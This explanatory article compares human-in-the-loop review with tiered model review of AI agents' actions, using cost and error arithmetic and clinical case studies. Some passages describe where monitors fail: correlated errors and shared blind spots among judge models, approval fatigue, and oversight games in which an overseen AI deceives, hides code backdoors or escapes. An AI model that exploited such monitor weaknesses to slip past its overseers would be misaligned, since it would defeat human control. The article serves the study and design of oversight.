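# Human review or tiers of models: two designs for supervising AI systems

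## Two ways to place people in the supervision of AI

Supervising an AI system means monitoring what it produces or does, and correcting, blocking or reversing it where necessary. Organisations do this in two main ways. In direct human review, better known as human-in-the-loop, a person approves or rejects each output or action before it takes effect. In tiered review, one or more models check the outputs and actions first, and a person sees only what the models escalate. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this model-tier-in-the-loop. Hospitals, insurers and software companies all face the choice between the two. The choice is easiest to see with an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or editing files.

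### One stream of actions under each design

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions in a day. Most are small, such as opening a file, changing a line, running a test, or fetching a package from the internet. Under direct human review, a person reads each proposal and approves or rejects it. At ten seconds each, this takes one reviewer almost 28 hours, or about three and a half working days.

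Tiered review of a stream that size requires far less work from the person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can read files and edit a designated area but cannot use the network. The other 720 had to cross the sandbox's boundary, and a second model judged each one, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At ten seconds each, those three requests would take the user half a minute.

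OpenAI reports these figures for its own product and describes them as illustrative and dependent on the setting. They show how much a first check can reduce the number of actions passed on, but not whether the 713 approvals were right. Codex's manual mode would have asked the user about the 720 boundary crossings and let the other actions run, so even a product that offers direct review may use a fixed rule to exempt most actions from it.

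Each stage of checking is a tier, which clears a case, blocks it or passes it to the next tier. Escalation means passing a case to a stronger model or to a person. The model in a tier is often a classifier, a model (or a prompt to a model) that sorts cases into classes such as allow and block. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier in the coding tool Cursor. By the company's own count, it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent an explanation, which often lets the agent choose a safer step. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode.

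### How to measure a check

Five measures describe how well any check works, whether a person or a model carries it out. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actions are bad because they would, for example, delete data the user needs or send a password to a stranger. A check flags 288 actions, of which 90 are bad and 198 are harmless.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of truly bad cases in the whole stream before any check | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
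| Catch rate (recall) | Share of truly bad cases that the check stops or flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Miss rate | Share of truly bad cases that the check lets through | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of harmless cases that the check flags | 198 of 9,900, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly bad | 90 of 288, or 31% |

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were bad, a check with the same catch rate and false alarm rate would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 harmless ones. Precision would fall to about 4%, and a reviewer would read about 23 flags for each bad action found. Bad actions are rare in most real streams, so reviewers can face a tedious queue even when the check has a good catch rate.

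A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the company's classifier caught 89%, but these figures don't measure how many harmless commands either would have stopped. Computing a catch rate requires knowing which cases were dangerous. Real traffic contains too few such cases, so both Trębacz and colleagues and Gomes and McPeak added synthetic ones to their tests.

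Calibration also matters when a tier escalates cases based on its own confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on about nine in ten of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence.

How often reviewers catch errors depends on the conditions they work under. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a doctor passes over a shadow on a scan because the software marked the scan as normal. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish this from approval fatigue, in which users who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue builds up with volume, while automation bias can affect even the first case of the day, so sending a person fewer cases could reduce fatigue without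 reducing the bias.

### Seeing, deciding and answering

Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, someone whose feedback helps train the model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The phrase conflates three questions: whether a person sees the case, whether they can change the outcome, and whether they are accountable for it.

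A reviewer needs more than an approval prompt to understand a case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 31 of them in part to approval prompts that told the user too little. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

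A person's power over the outcome depends on timing and authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as notification rather than control if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks. Authority means a formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that they often mention human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. It also distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Baum and Laux consider a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, to be in the loop but not an overseer.

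Answering for a case means being accountable to other people. Chaturvedi and colleagues adopt Bovens's account of public accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum may ask questions and pass judgment, and consequences may follow. A credit officer who signs a loan refusal may have to justify it to the customer or a regulator, even if a model drafted the supporting memo. A department head can answer for thousands of automated decisions that no one in the department read.

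Direct human review is attractive partly because it seems to give all three to one person, but it does so only while the reviewer reads carefully. A tired reviewer is still responsible but has lost most of the control. Tiered review separates the three by design. The Codex user saw 3 of 10,000 actions, and someone is still responsible for the other 9,997.

### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

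People can also supervise without approving each case. Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the system runs by default while the person watches and can step in, like an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Inattention holds up the work in the first design and lets everything through in the second, even when the two look similar, as when one system carries out a suggestion once a person approves it and another gives the person a short time to veto it.

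People can also check cases, or a sample of them, after the decisions have taken effect. This is too late to change those decisions, but it can change how the system handles later ones. The software company Red Hat calls it human-behind-the-loop and gives the audit of automated financial trades as an example. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux distinguish review after the fact from earlier review by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. By that test, a clerk who reads a week's letters on Friday, before anyone posts them, still reviews them in time.

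Samples matter for tiered review because people can use them to look for bad cases that the models cleared, but random samples often miss such cases when they are rare. The check in the table cleared 9,712 actions, including 10 bad ones. An auditor who drew 200 cleared actions a day at random would find at least one of the ten on fewer than one day in five.

A tiered system can combine all of these positions. The user approves or blocks the few escalated actions, may watch and interrupt the rest, and can review the logs later. Experienced users already move in this direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise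 from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to active monitoring. The company's data on its own product are consistent with that reading but cannot confirm it, because they do not include what users noticed or missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Many of these interruptions steer the agent's work, and they may or may not catch a dangerous action.

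### The case for each design

Direct human review brings in knowledge that the system lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists the user's context, preferences and expertise, along with the ability to adapt when requirements change or something unexpected happens. For example, only a folder's owner may know whether deleting it would be harmless or disastrous. Direct review also means that a named person made the decision and can explain it. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on testing agents, describes full human review as valuable for sensitive decisions but expensive, slow and inconsistent when people must apply it to everything.

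The argument for tiers starts from that weakness. According to *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, tiers lower costs, reduce reviewers' workload and send them less noise and more critical cases. These benefits are predictions, because the paper argues for an architecture and offers its measures as a starting point for later validation. One objection to tiers is that a person never sees a bad case that the models clear by mistake. Another is that people who rarely handle cases may lose the skill to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over as a system becomes more capable.

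### Why the choice became pressing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, companies deployed many more agents and gave them more autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex series of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

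Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each user prompt led to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than 100 actions. At 240 words a minute, that output would take ten minutes to read, and a typical session had about four prompts. Sessions that the company's classifier rated as expert averaged about 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt. In an earlier study of agents that customers built on its models, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. It thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

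Many users responded by giving up on the checks. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) say that time pressure, fatigue and information overload led them to stop reviewing what the prompts showed, so a long run of approvals may not be a sign of trust. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, actions had run on automatic approval, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". A fair comparison therefore compares tiers of models with direct review as people actually do it under load, including skipped prompts and blanket permissions. OpenAI, Cursor and Anthropic have each since put a model between the coding agent and its user, and Cursor and Anthropic have made this the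 default for many of their users.

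## What a chain of models does to errors, workload and cost

Tiered review shortens the human reviewer's queue, but the models also clear some dangerous cases by mistake. An example with invented rates and prices shows the size of each effect. The same arithmetic works with other figures.

A coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Tier 1, a small and cheap model, checks all of them. It catches 95% of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 8% of the harmless ones. Tier 2, a larger model, checks only what tier 1 flags. It sends a person 90% of the dangerous actions it receives and 5% of the false alarms. The person reads all of these and catches 90% of the dangerous ones.

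| Who checks | Cases received | Dangerous cases among them | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Tier 2 | 809 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| Person | 49 | 8.55 | 17.6% |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. The person reads 49 cases instead of 10,000, and about one in six is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. With tier 1 alone, the person would have to read 85 cases for each dangerous one, because 8% of the 9,990 harmless actions is about 800 false alarms.

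The person stops 7.7 of the 10 dangerous actions. The other 2.3 go ahead because tier 1 clears 0.5, tier 2 clears 0.95, and the person approves 0.86.

### Why catch rates multiply

In the example, an action reaches the person only if both tiers flag it. Doctors combine tests in the same way when they order a second test only for patients whose first test was positive. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the rules for such a series. Write r for a tier's catch rate and a for its false alarm rate, both measured on the cases that the tier receives. For a chain of n tiers:

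- catch rate of the chain = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- false alarm rate of the chain = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

The two models together therefore catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of dangerous actions and raise a false alarm on 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of harmless ones. Adding a tier can never raise the share of dangerous actions caught, because no catch rate exceeds 1. A perfect human reviewer at the end of this chain could stop only 8.55 of the 10 dangerous actions, and a third model with a 90% catch rate would lower that number to 7.7.

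Precision, by contrast, rises with each tier. Before any check, the odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 999. Each tier multiplies the odds for the cases it flags by r/a. Tier 1 multiplies them by about 12, to 1 to 84, and tier 2 by 18, to 1 to 4.7, which means 17.6% of the actions flagged by both tiers are dangerous. Any tier that flags dangerous cases more readily than harmless ones improves precision. If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, 68% of the actions the same chain sent to the person would be dangerous.

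Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) simulated this trade-off for COVID-19 tests in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, using a population of 100,000 with 20,000 infections. A rapid test that caught 70% of infections gave 2,400 false positives. Confirming its positives with a laboratory test that caught 90% of infections cut the false positives to 48 and required only 16,400 laboratory tests. But the two tests in sequence missed 7,400 infections, compared with 2,000 for the laboratory test alone.

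The second test can also recheck what the first one cleared, with a positive from either counting as a positive result. In the simulation, this rule found 19,400 of the 20,000 infections but gave 3,952 false positives. For two tiers, the catch rate under this rule is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). If tier 2 in the invented example performed as well on the actions tier 1 cleared as on those it flagged, the person would receive 1,269 actions to review, including 9.95 of the 10 dangerous ones.

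### When direct review catches more

If the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions in the short queue, the whole chain catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 77% of all dangerous actions. Direct review catches more only if people stay above 77% across all 10,000 actions. In general, the break-even point is the models' combined catch rate multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate on the queue the models produce.

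By this rule, the chain catches more dangerous cases than direct review only if the short queue makes the reviewer considerably better. A reviewer who was equally good on 49 cases and on 10,000 would catch more by reading everything, because the models can drop dangerous cases from the queue but can't add any. In this example, the reviewer's catch rate on all 10,000 cases would have to be below 85.5% of the rate on the 49. Alternatively, the last model can block cases itself, as Cursor's classifier does. Without a person, the example's two tiers would stop 85.5% of dangerous actions, but they would also block about 40 harmless ones.

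How far a reviewer's catch rate falls under load has to be measured. The paid testers of Claude Code caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, far below 77%, but that result alone does not show how many they would have caught with a short queue.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the effect of load on a reviewer. Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or a block. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. When every action went to a reviewer with a capacity of 50 cases, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 72% of actions, as scored by a model, reduced this to 22%. With a capacity of 10, 69% got through under full review and 56% under selective review at its best setting.

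Under full review, the simulated reviewer caught between 31% and 61% of dangerous actions. No people took part, and the decline follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, so these numbers cannot settle the comparison, but they do show how sensitive the comparison is to fatigue. By the same formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would read the example's 49 cases without error but would catch only about 21% of the dangerous actions when reading all 10,000. The formula leaves out the breaks that real reviewers take, but also the mistakes they make when fresh.

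### What the checks cost

Every case pays for tier 1, but only escalated cases pay for the later stages. If c is the price of one check at each stage and e is the share of its cases that a stage escalates, the expected cost is:

cost per case = c₁ + e₁ × c₂ + e₁ × e₂ × c₃ + …

Suppose that a check costs $0.001 at tier 1, $0.02 at tier 2 and $2 with a person (two minutes at $60 an hour). The 10,000 actions then cost $10 at tier 1, $16 at tier 2 and $97 for the person, or about $123 in total. Having a person review every action would cost $20,000. In the chain, the person reads only 0.5% of the actions but accounts for nearly four fifths of the cost, so the total depends more on how many cases tier 2 passes on than on the price of either model.

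The order of the models also affects cost. If their errors are independent, swapping them would not change the person's queue, but the more expensive model would then check all 10,000 actions, raising the total to about $298.

These figures leave out the harm from missed cases. Suppose each dangerous action that goes ahead costs L dollars, and a direct reviewer catches 90% across the full stream. The chain then costs $123 + 2.3L, and direct review costs $20,000 + 1.0L. The two are equal when L is about $15,200, and above that direct review is cheaper. If the direct reviewer catches only 80%, the threshold rises to about $65,000. At 77% or below, no value of L makes direct review cheaper, because it costs more and catches no more. A higher base rate lowers the threshold. With 100 dangerous actions instead of 10 and a 90% catch rate, it falls to about $1,500.

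An expensive miss does not by itself justify having a person read everything, because there are looser chains between the two designs. The table keeps the reviewer at 90% regardless of queue length, which favors the longer queues.

| Design | Cases the person reads | Dangerous actions stopped, of 10 | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tiers must flag | 49 | 7.7 | $123 |
| Tier 1 only | 809 | 8.55 | $1,627 |
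| Either tier can flag | 1,269 | 8.96 | $2,731 |
| Direct review | 10,000 | 9.0 | $20,000 |

Dropping tier 2 and letting the person read all 809 flags is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about $1,800. Using tier 2 to recheck what tier 1 cleared is worthwhile above about $2,700. On these assumptions, direct review becomes the cheapest of the four options only when a miss costs about $384,000. A designer can make similar trade-offs within one tier by changing the confidence threshold at which it flags a case.

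### Constitutional Classifiers++ as a production example

Anthropic uses a chain of this kind to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computing several versions need. The figures are Anthropic's own. They come from real traffic and the company's systems, so they are good evidence of how much computing the chain needs, but they do not measure what a reviewer would save, because no person is part of this chain.

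Anthropic started with a single large classifier that read every exchange. It then switched to a newer large classifier and put a model about a third of that classifier's size in front of it, which escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the chain uses about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, of which the small model accounts for 77%. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. The new system used 5.4 times less computing than the original classifier, but the newer large classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so the chain contributed less than a factor of two.

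The first tier used most of the computing, so Anthropic replaced its small model with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computing, so the formula's first term nearly disappears. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which gives about 0.055 per exchange. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which again matches the reported reduction. The final system needs about 40 times less computing than the single large classifier.

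Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also explains why a cheap first tier can work. If the first tier only escalates requests, a false alarm leads to one more check instead of a refusal that annoys a user, so the designers can let it flag far more traffic than they would be willing to refuse.

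In December 2025, Anthropic measured the flag rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally classifies live traffic without acting on it. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries, while the first generation had refused 0.38%. Fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%. The flag rate does not show what share of the flagged queries were harmful, so the precision of the flags remains unknown.

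### When models make the same mistakes

Developers often know only each model's error rate when tested alone. Multiplying those rates to estimate how often all the models fail at once assumes that they err independently, and there is good evidence that they don't.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If wrong answers were random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and the models' departures from human ratings were correlated. On the first leaderboard, models from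 the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models had more similar errors on all three datasets, even after allowing for a shared company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how such similarity affects one model's judgment of another. The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once for a free answer. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judge models. Their measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The judges then marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing a solution.

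Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This partly reflects accuracy, because accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%. A separate comparison of 130 models found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. The design shows correlation, not cause, and the similarity measure covers only multiple-choice answers.

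A tier that can only allow or block an action can make only one error on a dangerous action, which is to allow it. It therefore matters how often two models fail on the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

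Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. Nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A third of the items were those on which the annotators disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" are disputed readings. But shared difficulty explained only a small part of the correlation.

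Suppose that tier 1 and tier 2 in the invented example keep their catch and false alarm rates when tested alone, but their errors have a correlation of 0.39, Kohli's figure. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the joint catch rate of two dependent tests in series as r₁ × r₂ plus the covariance between the tests. The joint false alarm rate gains a similar term.

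| Result, before the person decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both must flag: cases the person reads | 49 | 280 |
| Both must flag: dangerous actions among them | 8.55 | 8.81 |
| Both must flag: precision | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| Either can flag: dangerous actions that neither flags | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Shared misses slightly help the chain in which both tiers must flag. That chain loses an action if either model misses it, so it loses fewer when both miss the same ones. Shared false alarms hurt the chain because tier 2 now agrees with many of tier 1's mistakes. The queue grows almost sixfold, and the cost rises from $123 to about $586. If the longer queue tires the reviewer, the small gain in the ceiling may disappear.

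Shared misses do harm a design that uses the second model as a safety net. Over 100 such batches, with 1,000 dangerous actions in all, 31 would get past both models instead of 5. Direct review would then become cheaper than this design once a miss costs more than about $64,000, down from $384,000. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, describe the same asymmetry, in which shared misses weaken a pair of tests when either can raise the alarm and shared false alarms weaken it when both must agree.

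The checking models may also share the agent's blind spots, a risk in both designs. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. A tier could likewise approve a harmful command for the same mistaken reason that led the agent to propose it. If each tier in the example caught only 80% of the agent's own mistakes, the chain would catch 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 58%, and direct review would match it at a catch rate of 58% instead of 77%. Catch rates measured on dangerous actions from another source would not reveal this drop.

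### Chains of overseers weaker than the system they check

A cheap first tier is often a weaker model than the agent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how much a gap in ability matters, using four games in which a model tries to defeat an overseer. In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a hidden flaw, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company.

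Engels and colleagues rated general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and estimated how skill on each side of each game changes with general ability. They then calculated the outcome of a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one, and so on. This differs from tiered review, where the tiers sort a stream of cases. The probabilities multiply in the chain too, because every step must succeed.

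When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed would succeed in half of the debates. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. Extra steps help only when the overseer has an advantage over an opponent of equal ability. For a 400-point gap and an overseer who would win 10 games in 11 against an equal, the paper's formulas give a success rate of 50% with one step, 58% with two steps of 200 points, and 56% with three steps. If the overseer has no such advantage, the rate is 9% with one step and 6% with two.

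In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to code review, opponents gained more. Two steps were best over a limited range of gaps, and a single step was best beyond it. Stronger models did better at this game because they more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

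The models played only single steps, and the results for whole chains are calculations that assume the steps are independent. The opponents were also instructed to deceive, and agents may go wrong differently in practice. Still, the overseer's chances in these games depended on the gap between the two models. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps the same cheap first tier widens that gap, so it would need to remeasure the tier's catch rate on the new agent's actions.

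## Clinical AI: the proposal for tiers of models and a test of it

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (April 2026), by Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, proposes arranging the models that check clinical AI in tiers, much as hospitals have long sorted patients. In a hospital, a nurse sees most patients first, a doctor sees those the nurse refers, and a specialist sees the hardest cases. The three researchers coined the name model-tier-in-the-loop. Two of them work for a company that sells clinical AI, and their paper reports no measurements.

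The design begins with fixed clinical rules, such as blocking a drug when the patient's record lists an allergy to it. Cheap models then decide what kind of check each case needs. Mid-level models screen widely for possible dangers, and the most capable models look only at the cases still in dispute. A clinician reviews what remains and makes the final decision.

The argument for this order is that a mid-level model that screens widely raises many false alarms, and without a stronger model behind it, all of them would go to the clinician. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4 checked 10,000 real radiology reports and only 6% of its flags pointed to an actual error, or about 15 false alarms for each error found.

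Zabolotnii and colleagues predict three benefits, in cost, workload and precision, and all of them depend on this stronger tier. It reviews few cases, which keeps costs down, and it filters out most of the false alarms before they reach a person.

### Measures for the tiers and the reviewer

The proposal treats clinical AI as a measuring instrument that needs regular checks against reference cases. Five of its 16 measures directly concern escalation and human review.

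| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Escalation precision | Share of escalations that genuinely required a higher tier |
| False positive attenuation | How much the number of false alarms shrinks from one tier to the next |
| Review burden | Average time per case that a person reviews |
| Override rate | Share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Critical cases as a share of all cases that reach the person |

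Suppose a mid-level model screens 1,000 patient records and flags 200, of which 16 contain a real danger and 184 do not. A top model re-examines the 200 and passes 61 to a clinician, 15 of them real. False alarms fall from 184 to 46, so false positive attenuation is 4. The signal-to-noise ratio is 15 of 61, or 25%, compared with 8% if all 200 had gone to the clinician.

The top model also dismissed one real danger, which neither measure is designed to detect. False positive attenuation would still be 4 if the model had dismissed ten. None of the 16 measures counts the dangerous cases that a tier dismisses, although a hospital could count them by testing the system on reference cases with known answers.

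Some of the other measures are hard to interpret alone. A good top tier removes the easy false alarms and leaves the clinician with harder cases, so the average time per case may rise while the total work falls. To find the total, a hospital would need to multiply the review burden by the number of cases. A low override rate can mean that the outputs were right or that the reviewer approved them with little checking. To measure escalation precision, someone has to decide which escalations were "genuinely" necessary, and even a harmless case may look alarming enough to justify a second opinion.

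### The three benefits in a test on radiology reports

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested a related design on 1,000 reports from a hospital database, divided equally between X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They compared three ways to find errors. In the first, a strong model, OpenAI's o3, checked each report in a single pass. In the second, a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, removed everything except the findings and conclusions, and o3 then checked what was left. The third kept this step but split o3's work into two passes, one to list possible errors and another to re-examine them. Doctors then reviewed every flagged report.

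| Design | Reports sent to a person | Real errors among them | Precision | Cost of the models | Total cost at $3 per human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 192 | 12 | 6.3% | $9.72 | $586 |
| Two passes | 164 | 13 | 7.9% | $6.85 | $499 |
| Three passes | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | $5.58 | $270 |

All three benefits appeared. The total cost fell by $316, almost all of it from savings in reviewers' time, since the bill for the models fell by only about $4. It is unclear how many false alarms the last pass removed, because the paper gives 88 both as the number of possible errors that pass checked and as the number of reports that went to a person.

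The study also cannot show what share of errors the passes caught, because the doctors read only flagged reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes error rates as high as 15% to 20% under heavy workloads, with 3% to 5% of those errors posing a real risk of delay or harm. At such rates, 1,000 reports would contain 150 to 200 errors but only about 5 to 10 risky ones. The 14 errors the three passes found could be most of the risky errors or a small fraction of all errors. The same paper reports that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences.

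### How Tiered Agentic Oversight works

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a fuller version of the idea before the proposal appeared, described in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, which the proposal cites. Their system, TAO, uses models that play the parts of clinical staff. In one example, a doctor has prescribed the wrong medication to a 21-year-old woman who is on home dialysis and has a pacemaker, and asks for a 50-word text message to apologise to her.

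A model called the recruiter reads the case and lists the expertise the case needs. For the apology, it chose a pharmacist, a specialist in internal medicine and an expert in medical ethics or risk management. A second model, the router, assigns each of these roles to a tier. Tier 1 has up to three agents for quick screening, tier 2 has up to two for specialised review, and tier 3 has at most one for complex or critical cases. Each agent is a general-purpose model instructed to play its role, and no agents can be added after the router has assigned the roles.

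Each agent returns an opinion with four parts:

- a risk level, which is low, medium, high or critical
- its confidence in that assessment, from 0 to 1
- its reasoning in words
- a flag that recommends escalation or does not

Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns. A single flag is enough to request escalation, but the next tier may refuse it. If it refuses, it returns the case with feedback, and the case goes no higher. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the escalations from tier 1, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from tier 2. These rates do not show whether the refusals were right. Refusals reduce the higher tier's workload, but they also create another point at which the system can underestimate a dangerous case.

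A final decision agent then reads the case, every opinion, summaries of the discussions and a few worked examples. It gives a risk level, an explanation and a recommendation. In the apology example, the first two tiers rated the risk as high and the final agent raised it to critical. It recommended investigating the error immediately, reporting it to regulators and seeking legal advice.

TAO's final agent assesses every case, including those that never left tier 1, so it can correct the lower tiers' mistakes. This makes TAO different from a chain in which each tier can close a case for good. The tiers' catch rates therefore do not simply multiply.

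### Results on five benchmarks

Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested TAO on five sets of health-related questions and requests and compared it with ten other methods. Five of these used a single model, for example with extra safety instructions or instructions to play all three tiers. The others used several models that voted, debated or took on medical roles. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

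| Benchmark | What it tests | Model alone | Best other method | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to 450 unethical or unsafe medical requests | 4.42 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Red Teaming | Share of appropriate answers to difficult clinical prompts | 48.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | 200 multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.8% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a given ethical principle, in 62 scenarios | 53.2% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
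| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful requests that combine text and images | 84.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |

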